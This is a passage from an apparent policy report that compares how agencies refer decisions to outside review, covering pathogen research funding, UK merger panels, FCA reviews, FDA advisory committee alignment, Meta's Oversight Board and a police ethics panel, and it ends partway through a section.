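One reason is that HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated", the wording used in the trigger. An expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough, but the NIH institute that funds most of this research, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had written its own guidance on applying them.

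That guidance told staff to err on the side of including projects, which is also evidence against a deliberate attempt to avoid review. The institute had a committee check which projects to refer, so the decision did not rest with a single programme officer. All the referrals came from this institute, which is unsurprising because other parts of HHS rarely or never fund such work.

Nobody has published the number of eligible projects. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that, according to NIH officials, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. But most research on a dangerous pathogen does not make it more dangerous, so dividing four by this number would be misleading. The 21 NIH projects or awards affected by the 2014 pause were closer to the right kind of research, although the pause used a different definition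 and covered work that might not have qualified under the 2017 policy.

Researchers also changed some projects before they reached the group. When the institute's committee decides that a proposal needs departmental review, the researchers can accept the review, change or remove the work that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. The trigger may therefore have discouraged some risky experiments without adding to the count of referrals. But if researchers redesign an experiment to avoid review, the departmental group never checks whether the new version is safer.

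The funding agency has clear reasons not to refer projects. A referral delays research that the agency wants to support, and in two of the four cases the agency did not fund the enhancement work in the end. These reasons make the vague wording more worrying than it would be with a neutral screener, though they do not prove that the agency withheld projects from review.

By December 2025, HHS had still not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendations about the trigger and the group's transparency. The government had by then moved away from case-by-case review. In May 2025, an executive order called for a new policy and, in the meantime, a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH suspended the affected projects the following month. In March 2025, members of Congress had introduced bills that would require an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk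 life science research.

### Mergers in the United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates mergers that might harm competition in the UK. It can act on a notification from the companies, a complaint or public information, according to Ashurst's *UK merger control*. The legal test is whether a merger may be expected to cause a "substantial lessening of competition", which could allow the merged company to raise prices or offer worse service.

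The investigation has two phases. According to Global Legal Post, a senior CMA official makes the phase 1 decision. Four people from a panel of 23 run phase 2. Panel members have relevant experience and are independent of the CMA's executive staff. Unlike the other reviewers in this comparison, these four make the final decision themselves.

If the official finds a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, the law generally requires a referral to phase 2. The main exceptions are for markets too small to justify the cost and for companies that offer an acceptable solution, such as selling part of the business. The trigger is mandatory, but a person has to judge whether the evidence meets it.

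CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* shows how few deals reach the panel:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers considered, formally or informally | 848 | 1,037 | 881 |
| Investigated at phase 1 | 56 | 38 | 39 |
| Investigated at phase 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Phase 2: cleared without conditions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 2: remedies accepted | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Phase 2: blocked | 2 | 0 | 1 |
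| Phase 2: abandoned or cancelled | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Over the three years, 14 percent of phase 1 cases went on to phase 2, or 0.7 percent of all the mergers the CMA considered. The more important selection therefore happens before phase 1, when the CMA decides which mergers to investigate.

The panel often prohibits a merger or requires remedies instead of simply clearing it. Yearly totals from the Law Society cover 197 phase 2 outcomes from 2005/06 to 2025/26. The panel cleared 76 mergers (39 percent) and intervened in 77 (also 39 percent), prohibiting 21 and requiring remedies in 56. The companies abandoned or cancelled the remaining 44. Some probably expected to lose, while others may have run out of time or money.

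#### Why fewer mergers reach the panel

The share of phase 1 cases that went to phase 2 fell from 18 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2025, while the number of mergers the CMA considered rose slightly. Compass Lexecon (2026), an economics consultancy that works on merger cases, counted eight significant interventions in 2025, the fewest in 20 years. The count included mergers cleared only with remedies and those that went to phase 2. The consultancy concluded that the level of merger activity did not explain the drop. More investigations would bring it more work, but the CMA's own figures also show a decline that the number of mergers cannot explain.

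Political pressure is one possible cause of the decline in cases, but two government interventions in 2025 came too late to have started it. The government removed the CMA's chair in January and told the regulator in May to pay more attention to economic growth. The largest fall in both phase 1 and phase 2 cases came between 2023 and 2024. Compass Lexecon (2026) called it an obvious hypothesis that the chair's removal had affected the CMA's approach. Political pressure may still have kept the numbers low, or officials may have anticipated it.

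Companies can also settle before a referral. In the year to March 2026, the CMA concluded a record low of 32 phase 1 inquiries, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. It referred four mergers and accepted commitments from the companies instead in another four. Such settlements can protect competition at much lower cost than a phase 2 investigation. But CMA officials negotiate them, so the panel does not decide whether the commitments are enough.

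The panel cleared 40 percent of phase 2 mergers in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. If the only change had been that officials stopped referring the weakest cases, this share should have fallen. The figures therefore show no sign of better selection, but with only 19 cases, one or two decisions could change that result.

#### The plan to replace the panel

In January 2026 the UK government proposed abolishing the panel system for phase 2, as Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* reported. The government's *Refining our competition regime* says that the new model would make the CMA's board more involved and accountable while keeping the regulator independent of ministers. In May the government announced a Competition Reform Bill to replace the panel with a "new and more consistent decision-making model", according to the law firm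 Norton Rose Fulbright. By the end of October 2026, the government had not published its response to the consultation.

The argument for the change is that the CMA's leaders have to answer to Parliament for major decisions that the law bars them from making. The CMA supports the change and describes the current separation as left over from before 2014, when two different bodies did the work. Its leaders would gain power, but they are right that Parliament cannot easily hold a chief executive responsible for a decision by four independent panel members.

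Abolishing the panel would remove the main protection against the CMA confirming its own first impression. Macfarlanes says the proposal completes a move away from "a genuinely independent second look". A new pool of outside experts would still contribute, but the CMA's leaders would be responsible for the decisions. The consumer group Which? called the reasoning for abolishing the panel flawed and said the government had not thought enough about unintended consequences.

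### "Skilled person" reviews of financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, legally called a "skilled person" but usually a professional services firm. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* gives two broad reasons for ordering a review: it is concerned about some of the firm's activities, or it wants further analysis. Supervisors compare a review with their other tools and choose whatever they consider effective and proportionate. They therefore rely on their own judgment, without a checklist like the EU's for medical devices.

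The FCA ordered 31 reviews in the 2025/26 financial year. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews, followed by controls and risk management with eight. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so it sends well under 1 percent of them to a skilled person each year. But most of these firms give no cause for concern, and the FCA does not publish how many cases its supervisors considered for review.

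The regulator sets the scope of the review and the firm pays for it. The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. The FCA therefore has less financial reason than most screeners to avoid a referral, though it still needs staff to define the questions and act on the answers. A supervisor may also reasonably decide that a multimillion-pound review would be out of proportion to a small firm's problem.

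The firm also often chooses its reviewer. Regulated firms appointed the skilled person in 26 of the 31 cases, and the FCA appointed the other five. Firms also made the appointment in all eight further reviews that the FCA commissioned between April and June 2026. The FCA has to approve the firm's choice, but a reviewer who hopes for more work from financial firms may still hesitate to be harsh, and only 11 reviewers carried out the 31 reviews. The firm has less influence when the regulator selects the reviewer directly, even if the firm still pays.

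The FCA's annual figures cover the costs and subjects of reviews but not their results. An FCA summary reproduced by the trade body NPA describes one case. Whistleblowers raised concerns about the competence of a firm's leaders and its treatment of consumers. This led to a skilled person review, and the firm took steps to meet its obligations. The review may have prompted those steps, but the firm might have taken them anyway under ordinary pressure from supervisors.

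### What low referral rates mean

| System | Who screens | Main criteria | Referral rate | Effect of the full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Outside experts, after the notified body checks for exemptions | Novelty, known health concerns, more serious incidents | About 10% of screened applications, 2022–2025 | Advice, usually to collect more clinical data; effect on certificates not counted |
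| US gene-transfer trials | Panel members until 2016, then local committees with NIH's agreement | From 2016: others cannot assess the trial adequately, and its methods or risks are unfamiliar | Exceptional cases only from 2016; reviews ended in 2019 | Advice to researchers and regulators |
| US pathogen research | The agency considering whether to fund it | Research "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pandemic pathogens | 4 projects since 2017; number eligible unknown | Two projects funded with changes; no enhancement work funded in the other two |
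| UK mergers | A senior official of the regulator | Realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition | 14% of phase 1 cases, 2023–2025 | Binding decision; 8 of 19 mergers cleared without conditions |
| UK financial firms | The regulator's supervisors | Concern about a firm, or a need for more analysis | 31 reviews in 2025/26; number considered unknown | Findings for the regulator to act on; results not counted |

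A low referral rate does not by itself show that a screener is avoiding review. The EU's screening experts have little to lose from a referral, yet they ask for a full opinion in only about one case in ten. CMA officials have more to lose, but they refer a slightly larger share of their phase 1 cases. In both systems, many cases are routine.

There is more reason to suspect that too few cases are referred when referral goes against the screener's interests and nobody knows how many cases were eligible. Pathogen research fits this description best. The funder wants the project to go ahead, the trigger for referral is vague, and HHS has no reliable way of finding projects that should have been referred to it but were not. Local committees for gene-transfer trials had a milder version of the same conflict after 2016. For medical devices, the weak point is the notified body's decision on exemptions,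 which comes before the independent screening.

The results of the full reviews also offer some evidence about whether the trigger for referral is too strict, but they can't settle the question. After referral, NIH funded none of the four pathogen projects exactly as proposed, but this doesn't show that the group would have found problems in other projects. If a funder had 40 eligible projects and referred only the four most alarming, the reviewers could object to all four even if the other 36 were safe. To find out whether the trigger is too strict, someone would have to examine the projects that fell just short of referral.

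Changes in referral rates over time are more informative, because they can show that something other than the written criteria is affecting referrals. The EU's rate fell from 24 percent to 2 percent in a year and then rose again, and the CMA's fell by almost half in two years. The FDA's rate also varied widely under the same 2007 law. These changes can't be seen in the criteria or in a single year's figures, which is a good reason to publish the numbers of eligible cases and referrals every year.

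A more direct test would be to send a random sample of the rejected cases for full review. If the reviewers found nothing important, the low rate would be much easier to defend, while serious problems would show that the screening was too strict. The official accounts of these five systems do not report any such check. In the EU, about 240 device applications went without a full opinion from 2022 to 2025, and reviewing one in 20 of them would have meant only 12 extra opinions in four years.

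## How often outside panels change the outcome

A review changes the outcome if the decision-maker acts differently because of it. This is hard to observe because nobody can see what the decision-maker would have done without the panel. Most researchers have therefore measured the alignment rate, the share of a panel's recommendations that an agency's later action matched. Much of this research is about the FDA's committees because they usually vote in public on specific questions.

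### How often the FDA agrees with its committees

The FDA's action matched its drug committees' recommendations in 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent, according to Daval and colleagues, whose count of 409 committee meetings also showed the fall in referrals. The rate was almost the same for new drugs, new uses of existing drugs and safety measures, and was lowest in 2014, at 73 percent. The researchers treated the majority vote on the main question as the committee's recommendation and searched approval records, drug labels and press releases for what the FDA had done by the end of November 2022. They left out ties, votes that a later vote replaced and a few actions they could not classify.

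Other studies found slightly lower rates. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's action matched 78 percent of the recommendations. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a match rate of 85 percent for 88 drug meetings. Both studies checked what the FDA had done within a year, and the later one counted tied votes as mismatches.

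The FDA was much slower to act on safety advice. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reported that in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the FDA's action differed from the recommendation in 13 of 27 meetings about safety measures, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. In 12 of the 13, the FDA had not taken a recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who usually allowed the FDA much more time, found that its actions matched 23 of 26 safety votes. The FDA may therefore often follow safety advice late, though the two studies covered different years and products.

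In *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, Lavertu and Weimer (2011) analysed drug and device decisions from 1997 to 2006. They found that the FDA was more likely to approve a product, and did so sooner, when a larger share of committee members voted in favour. Zhang and colleagues found more mismatches when the committee was divided. The FDA may give more weight to a confident committee, but the same pattern would appear if it ignored committees altogether, because strong evidence would persuade both more members and the FDA's own staff.

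### The FDA looks stricter after one year than after several

Daval and colleagues compared votes on new drugs with the FDA's decisions at two points in time:

| Vote and FDA action | One year after the vote | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, approved | 127 | 142 |
| Positive vote, not approved | 22 | 5 |
| Negative vote, not approved | 58 | 40 |
| Negative vote, approved | 8 | 20 |
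| Total | 215 | 207 |
| Alignment rate | 86% | 88% |

The last column leaves out the first votes on eight drugs that later went back to a committee.

The FDA's rate of agreement with the committee hardly changed, but when they disagreed, the FDA went from usually being stricter to usually being more lenient. After one year there were 30 mismatches, and the FDA was stricter in 22 of them. By November 2022 there were 25 mismatches. The FDA had approved 20 drugs after negative votes and withheld approval from five after positive ones.

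Much of this reversal comes from the way approval works. A company can respond to a refusal by collecting more data and trying again, whereas an approval usually lasts, so over the years more drugs move from "not approved" to "approved" than the other way. This raises the FDA's rate of agreement with positive votes and lowers it with negative ones, even if its opinion of the committees' advice never changes. The earlier study shows the same drift. After one year, the FDA had been stricter than the committee in 62 of 83 mismatches, but it later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had held back.

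Genevieve Kanter, the policy professor who also analysed the recent fall in meetings, wrote in a commentary on the later figures that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs", as Craven (2023) reported in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*. The one-year figures do not support this, because the FDA followed 85 percent of positive votes and 88 percent of negative ones. At least 12 of the 20 approvals after a negative vote came more than a year later, when new evidence may have been available. The FDA was also stricter than its advisers in both disagreements over withdrawing an accelerated approval, when it asked for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab that the committee had voted to keep.

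A better reason for concern is that the FDA approved all 20 drugs without taking any of them back to a committee, so no outside panel checked in public whether new evidence had resolved the original objections. Six other drugs got a second vote after a negative one, and all six won it. One was flibanserin, a treatment for low sexual desire in women, which had lost its first vote 11 to 0. But the FDA may have gone back to the committee only when the evidence had clearly improved.

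A mismatch does not always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. One committee voted to defer a decision on using the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer until more trial results arrived. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use. Daval and colleagues discuss this case among the mismatches, although the FDA followed the committee's advice. For two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the committees also wanted to wait for a trial's results, but the FDA approved the drugs before those results came in.

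### Correcting for chance agreement

Most committee votes are positive and the FDA eventually approves most of the drugs voted on, so the two would often agree even if their decisions were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 if two parties agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

The November 2022 figures for new drugs give the following calculation:

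- The committees voted in favour of 147 of 207 drugs (71.0 percent), and the FDA approved 162 (78.3 percent).
- If the two were unrelated, both would be favourable for 0.710 × 0.783, or 55.6 percent of the drugs.
- Both would be unfavourable for 0.290 × 0.217, or 6.3 percent.
- The expected agreement by chance is therefore 61.9 percent, compared with the 87.9 percent that Daval and colleagues observed.
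- Kappa is (87.9 − 61.9) ÷ (100 − 61.9), or about 0.68.

The FDA and its committees achieved about two thirds of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The one-year figures give almost the same result, 0.69. The votes and decisions are still strongly related, but an alignment rate of 88 percent sounds more impressive than it is because it includes agreement expected by chance.

Kappa cannot show what causes that relationship. Two doctors who have never met may have a high kappa when they separately examine the same X-rays.

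### Why agreement is not influence

Suppose a committee votes on 100 drugs. The agency already agrees with the committee on 85 of them, and it gives way on three of the other 15. Now suppose the agency already agrees on only 60 drugs but gives way on 28 of the other 40. The alignment rate is 88 percent in both cases, but the committee changed three decisions in the first case and 28 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to know what the agency thought before the meeting.

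There are good reasons to expect the committee and the FDA's staff to agree often. Both look at the same trials, and a drug with large benefits and few risks will impress both. Committee members also receive briefing papers before the meeting and hear a presentation from the FDA's staff before they vote, so some of the influence may run from the agency to the committee.

The FDA also chooses most of the cases and writes the questions. In September 2021 it asked its vaccine committee about a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged 16 or over, and the committee voted against it. According to Schneider, the FDA then added a question that was not on the agenda, about a third dose for people aged 65 or over and people at high risk. The committee supported this narrower use. A count based on the second question would show agreement, but one based on the first might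 show a mismatch, because the FDA later authorised a third dose for the general population without going back to the committee. Neither count would capture the committee's most likely influence, which was to delay the wider authorisation.

Applicants can respond to a panel before it meets. A company that expects hostile questions might run another trial, seek approval for fewer patients or withdraw its application. If the committee then supports the stronger application and the FDA approves it, the case counts as agreement, even though the prospect of review may have changed the outcome, as it did when researchers redesigned pathogen experiments to avoid a referral. Daval and colleagues excluded 31 meetings that the FDA had cancelled or postponed, some perhaps after the company changed its plans.

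The alignment rate can therefore overstate or understate a panel's influence. Daval and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, suggesting that the FDA may find its advisers convincing, that the advisers may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise meetings to favour the decision it wants. Their data cannot show how common each of these is.

### The aducanumab decision

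The best-known disagreement between the FDA and a committee was over aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen's two large trials, Study 301 and Study 302, had produced conflicting results. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs whether it was "reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness".

An agency that writes a panel's question cannot count on getting the answer it wants. Here, the wording seemed to favour the company. Before the question itself, the agency invited members to take into account further analyses of both trials, a smaller study and evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease. Even so, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes, according to Daval and Kesselheim.

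In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which is less demanding, whereas it had mainly asked the committee about evidence of effectiveness. The FDA published a short response to some of the members' points.

The committee did not prevent the approval, so this case counts as a failure of influence in a study of how often the FDA's decisions match its committees' votes. But Daval and Kesselheim describe the outcry from medical, legal and public health experts as unprecedented in the FDA's history. They also say that the US market largely rejected the drug and that the affair cast doubt on the FDA's decisions on other Alzheimer's drugs. Kesselheim had resigned from the committee over the approval, so he has a stake in this account. Doctors and insurers might also have rejected the drug without the vote, because they could read about the conflicting trials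 themselves, but the vote gave them a clear and public reason to distrust the approval.

### Whether review leads to safer drugs

A panel can change a decision for the worse, so a review isn't valuable just because it changes the outcome. Susan Moffitt, a political scientist, looked for evidence of better decisions among 565 drugs that the FDA approved between 1986 and 2009, including 224 that advisory committees had reviewed. *Does Advisory Committee Transparency Lead to Better Regulatory Decision Making?* (Gaffney, 2013) summarises her results.

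Drugs that a committee had reviewed were 2.5 times as likely to gain a boxed warning later, the FDA's most prominent safety label, even after Moffitt adjusted for the drugs' underlying risks. This does not show that review makes drugs more dangerous, because the FDA does not choose drugs for review at random. It was 3.75 times as likely to send a drug to a committee if the drug had priority status, which the FDA gives to major advances in treatment. The reviewed drugs may have been riskier in ways that Moffitt could not measure, or the public discussion may have led doctors to watch for side effects more closely.

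Moffitt also compared committees with and without conflicts of interest. A member with a financial conflict can take part only if the FDA grants a waiver. Drugs reviewed by committees without any waivers had significantly fewer safety alerts later. Members without financial ties may have been more willing to raise problems, or the FDA may have listened to them more. However, *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, published in The Regulatory Review, notes that the number of committees was small.

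The drugs may also have differed. The FDA can grant a waiver when it needs a particular person's expertise. That need is more likely with an unfamiliar drug, and unfamiliar drugs tend to produce more surprises. Daval and Kesselheim cite a study of 16 meetings, which found that members who needed waivers had published slightly more than the others. Moffitt's finding is a good reason to prefer reviewers without conflicts, but only weak evidence that holding a review prevents harm.

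A panel can be useful without changing a decision, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. According to Gaffney, the arthritis committee twice recommended approving it. But Daval and Kesselheim, citing Moffitt, write that two committee meetings on the drug led to the first reports in the popular press linking it to heart problems. A study of how often decisions match panel recommendations would record only the agreement about approval.

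### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds the Board through a trust and has to carry out its rulings on individual posts. The Board also makes wider recommendations, which Meta can reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, only eight of them referred by Meta, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board chose which to take and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Unlike the FDA's committees, it largely sets its own agenda and can look for cases where it suspects a mistake or the rules are unclear.

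Meta often reverses its original decision before the Oversight Board can rule. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page defines a "summary" decision as one in which Meta reverses itself after the Board has selected the case. Of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, so Meta's original decision was reversed in at least 48 percent of cases. The figure is higher if the Board overturned Meta in any of the other 34, but the annual report does not give the total number overturned.

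This is better evidence of influence than the FDA's alignment rate, because Meta acts on the post before the Board becomes involved, so researchers can compare the decision before and after. But in a summary case, the Board's selection may simply have prompted Meta's staff to look at the post again, and a good internal appeals system might have produced the same result.

Users seldom dispute decisions they consider correct, so the cases they appeal include an unusually large share of mistakes. A high reversal rate therefore doesn't mean that Meta gets half of its decisions wrong. The same selection affects Appeals Centre Europe, which issues non-binding decisions on disputes that users bring against several social media platforms in the EU. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could see the content in the year to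 March 2026.

The Board makes 65 decisions a year, so it can affect most users only through its recommendations. It had made 317 by August 2025 and classed 74 percent of them as implemented, in progress or work that Meta said it already did. That figure overstates the Board's influence because it includes work Meta was already doing. Published information confirmed that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations and partly implemented 47, about a third of the total. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

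The Board has tried to measure the effects of some of these changes. Meta used to remove many posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5 percent. The change may have caused the rise, but there was no comparison group, and news events could also have made people use the word more often.

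The Board can agree with a decision and still recommend changes. In June 2026 it published its first ruling on a disabled account. The digital rights group SMEX reported that the Board supported Meta's permanent ban but called for clearer rules and a better appeals process. A count of reversals would not include any effect of that advice.

### The West Midlands police ethics committee

West Midlands Police, which serves the area around Birmingham in England, has its own laboratory for developing data analysis and AI tools. In 2019 the force and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up a data ethics committee to advise on the laboratory's projects. The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its members include academics, lay people, and representatives of the police and the commissioner, so the review is only partly external.

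Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee's papers and interviewed 26 people for *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. They describe a committee that has no budget or powers of its own, meets every three months and sometimes considers the same project several times. The chief constable and the commissioner decide whether a project goes ahead. The researchers concluded that such a committee can improve police AI, but only if it has a clear role, support from the force's leaders and enough time to understand both the technology and how officers use it. Their assessment is not independent, because Oswald chairs the committee.

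The committee's influence is easiest to see in the design of particular tools. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes a chatbot for calls to 101, the UK's non-emergency police number. Members worried that callers would not realise they were talking to a machine, and the force made this clear to callers. Members also asked what would happen if the chatbot could not understand someone or if the call was an emergency. The force then redesigned the system so that callers could bypass the chatbot and speak to a person.

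Another project was an algorithm to estimate the risk of serious harm in stalking cases. The panel was concerned about how many people the algorithm would wrongly classify, and asked the developers to return after further work. The panel also suggested using software that searches video footage only for serious crimes, and says its concerns contributed to the policy for using that software.

An alignment rate would not be very useful here, because the panel mostly suggests changes to a project instead of voting for or against it. The force went ahead with the chatbot, for example, but changed it first. These examples are better evidence of influence than a count of approvals and rejections. But the panel selected them for its own annual report, and it does not publish how much of its advice the force rejected. The force might also have made some of the changes without being asked, since telling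 callers that they are talking to a machine is a well-known idea.

### How to measure a panel's effect

The cheapest improvement would be to record the agency's provisional decision before the panel meets. Staff would write down whether they would approve the product, on what conditions and how confident they were, and an independent archivist would keep this record sealed until the final decision. Researchers could then count how often the decision moved towards the panel's advice. For a body like the West Midlands panel, the sealed record could describe the design the developers would have used without the panel's advice.

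This method has two weaknesses. Staff might already have adjusted their provisional decision to what they expected the panel to say. New evidence could also arrive between the provisional and final decisions, so researchers would need similar cases without a panel to see how often decisions change anyway.

An agency could measure how referral changes outcomes by identifying cases in which a review seems useful but not essential and sending a random half of them to the panel. Any systematic difference between the two groups in approvals, conditions or later safety problems would then be an effect of the referral.

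For new drugs, such a trial would be slow. If review lowered the approval rate from 80 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 290 applications in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is 580 applications, more than the number of new drugs the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Differences in rare safety problems would take even longer to detect.

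Researchers could learn something sooner by comparing panels that differ for reasons unrelated to the product. In the study by Chaudhry and colleagues, about half of the voters were temporary members who had joined for a particular meeting. In 18 of the 88 meetings, the FDA's action matched the recommendation of either the temporary or the permanent members, but not both. The choice of members can therefore affect the recommendation. If the FDA drew members at random from a pool of qualified people, some panels would be stricter than others by chance, and researchers could check whether the FDA approved similar drugs less often after stricter panels reviewed them. This would measure the effect of the panel's advice, but not of holding a meeting at all.

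None of these methods fully measures how applicants prepare for a possible panel. If companies learn only after applying whether they will face one, those that do and those that don't will both have prepared for it. To measure the effect of that preparation, an agency would have to choose at random which types of product go to a panel, announce the choice before companies apply, and then compare the applications for the two groups of products.

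Experiments are much easier to run in content moderation because there are hundreds of thousands of appeals a year. Meta could take a random sample of appeals, send some to outside reviewers, have its own staff carefully review others again, and leave the rest to the normal process. Comparing the outside reviewers' decisions with the staff's would show how many reversals depend on having outsiders and how many only require a second look.

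## How the power to refer is used strategically

An official who can refer a decision to outside experts often also controls when the experts see it, who they are, what question they answer and what the public learns. Officials can use this control to get better advice or to get the answer they already want.

### Whether to refer

Political appointees run US government departments, but career civil servants do most of the work. Appointees typically stay for two or three years, while civil servants stay through changes of government and are hard to dismiss. An appointee who distrusts the staff's advice can ask an advisory committee instead. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) tested whether appointees do this.

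The researchers studied 16 cabinet-level departments and agencies from 1997 to 2017. They used a survey from 2007 and 2008 to estimate how liberal or conservative each department's senior career staff were. The Defense Department had the most conservative staff and the EPA the most liberal. They then compared how much each department used its committees on national policy under Republican and Democratic presidents. If appointees use committees to get around their staff, departments with liberal staff should use them more under Republicans, and those with conservative staff more under Democrats.

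| Per department per year | Average | Liberal staff: extra under a Republican president | Conservative staff: extra under a Democratic president |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy committees | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.09 (not statistically significant) |
| Committee meetings | 24.1 | 14.4 | 6.8 |
| Spending on committees | $1.78 million | No clear difference | $590,000 |

The result for meetings is the strongest. Departments with liberal staff held 14.4 more meetings a year under Republicans, which is 60 percent of the average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.5, so we can be fairly certain of the direction but not the size. The spending result deserves less weight. The underlying coefficient for Democratic presidents was not statistically significant, yet the interval reported for the $590,000 estimate is implausibly narrow, at less than $700 wide.

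The study covers only committees that advise on national policy. It does not show how an agency chooses individual cases, such as which drugs to refer.

### Politics, reputation or uncertainty

Agencies may also consult outsiders to protect their reputation. Susan Moffitt's *Promoting Agency Reputation Through Public Advice* (2010) examines this practice at the FDA. If a drug later harms patients, the agency can point out that independent physicians supported it too.

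Feinstein and Hemel looked for this motive by counting public criticisms of each agency by inspectors general, GAO and the editorial pages of two national newspapers. They found almost no increase in the use of committees after a bad year, when agencies would have the most reason to repair their reputations. An agency with 45 criticisms in a year created only 0.09 more committees the next year than one with 16. Agencies that used committees more did not receive less criticism or bigger budgets afterwards. The researchers also found no consistent link between the use of committees and tight budgets or heavy workloads.

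However, this is a weak test of the reputation motive, because an agency nervous about one drug would refer that drug, which would barely change its department's yearly total. The FDA's 1979 list gives priority to drugs that are controversial or hard to judge, and decisions about these drugs are the most likely to embarrass the agency.

Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts*, offers the more favourable explanation that agencies turn to committees to improve their expertise when they are sufficiently uncertain about policy. She analysed why agencies across the US government create and renew committees, and studied the FDA's committees in detail.

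Uncertainty and politics are hard to separate as motives for referral, because an appointee who distrusts the staff is also uncertain about the facts. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, the new Republican head of the EPA, withdrew a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water that the EPA had announced in the last days of the Clinton administration. She doubted that it sufficiently accounted for the costs. A working group of outside advisers found the staff's cost estimate credible, and in November she adopted the same limit. Other scientific findings and pressure from Congress may also have influenced her. She seems to have wanted to know whether the staff were right, but in the data this would look like a Republican appointee using a committee against liberal staff.

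Researchers could test whether an agency refers decisions because of scientific uncertainty or to protect its reputation by comparing scientifically difficult decisions that attract little public attention with scientifically clear ones that are controversial. An agency that wants information would mainly refer the difficult decisions, and one that wants political cover would mainly refer the controversial ones. Yearly totals of committees and meetings can't be used for this comparison because they don't distinguish between the two.

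### When to refer

An official who has to consult outsiders may still decide how much happens before those outsiders meet. The FDA's 2026 review of peptides is a recent example.

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Wellness clinics and online sellers promote injections of some unapproved peptides to heal injuries, build muscle or slow ageing, although there is little evidence from humans that they work. Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs themselves, want permission to make them. In 2023 the FDA put several on a list of ingredients with significant safety concerns. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has called himself a "big fan" of peptides and promised to loosen the restrictions.

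On 15 April 2026 the FDA announced that its compounding committee would consider seven peptides in July. The same day, it said it would take 12 peptides off the list of safety concerns, and the removal took effect after seven days' notice, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The FDA had withdrawn its warning three months before its advisers met, although the removal did not allow pharmacies to make the peptides.

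According to DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads* (2026), the law requires the health secretary to "convene and consult" an advisory committee before issuing regulations on these ingredients. But the secretary can issue them before consulting the committee if he decides that this is "necessary to protect the public health".

Officials who cannot skip a review can still reduce the time reviewers have. Under the first Trump administration, the EPA stopped giving its air-quality panel a separate look at the staff's last report before the public saw it. In 2019 the EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, refused the panel's request for more time. The five-year cycle for these reviews gave him some reason to hurry, but a rushed panel is less likely to find problems.

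A review can also come too late for anyone to act on it. In June 2015 the Obama administration announced a committee on the detention of migrant families. The committee approved its report in October 2016, weeks before the presidential election, and called for an end to family detention except in rare cases. The next administration adopted the opposite policy and never convened the committee.

A change of leadership can make referral more attractive, because new leaders have less to fear from reviewers who might criticise their predecessors' decisions. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reported that the FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, decided in 2026 to restore the routine use of advisory committees and to ask them about controversial decisions made under his predecessor, Marty Makary.

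### Whom to ask

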